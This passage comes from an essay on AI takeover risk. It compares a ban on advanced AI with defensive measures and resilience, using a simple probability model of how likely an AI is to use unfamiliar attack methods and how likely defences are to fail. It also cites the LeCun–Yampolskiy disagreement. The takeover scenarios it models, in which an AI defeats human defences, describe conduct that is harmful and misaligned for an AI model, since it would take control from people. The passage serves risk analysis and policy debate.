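Someone who thinks that *u* is tiny and that defences would work has good reason to side with Ricón, because prevention would have to be very reliable to do as well as those defences. Someone who thinks *u* is large should prefer prevention even if it would probably fail.

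But people can favour prevention without believing in strange strategies. Suppose *u* is only 0.01, and people are so slow to build defences that *k* falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Prevention would then need only a 20% chance of holding to do as well. Yudkowsky also has this reason, since he doubts that people would build their defences in time. Anyone arguing against prevention therefore has to show both that an AI would have to use familiar methods and that people would actually block them.

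There is also a case for resilience if *u* is large, as long as people would survive the first use of each new method. Each surprise would then add to the list of known methods, and *u* would gradually fall. The Pegasus attack, for example, became a known method once Google's researchers had figured out how it worked. But if a single surprise could be decisive, people would learn about the method too late to defend against it.

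This is close to what divides LeCun from Roman Yampolskiy, another of the podcast's guests. Koçak and colleagues report that both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects a continuing game of cat and mouse, whereas Yampolskiy says that an existential risk, unlike an ordinary security breach, allows no second chance. Across thousands of pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk, Koçak and colleagues found that people differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. More evidence could help settle disagreements of that kind, but not differences in values.

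People could also combine better defences with a ban. With *k* cut to 0.05 and *u* at 0.1, a ban with a 50% chance of holding would halve the chance of a takeover from 14.5% to about 7%. Even a ban that held for only a few years would give defenders more time. The two policies conflict if people treat better defences as permission to build. Suppose *u* is 0.4 and a ban has an 80% chance of holding. Without better defences, the ban would leave a 14% chance of a takeover. If governments dropped the ban because they trusted their new defences, the chance would rise to 43%.
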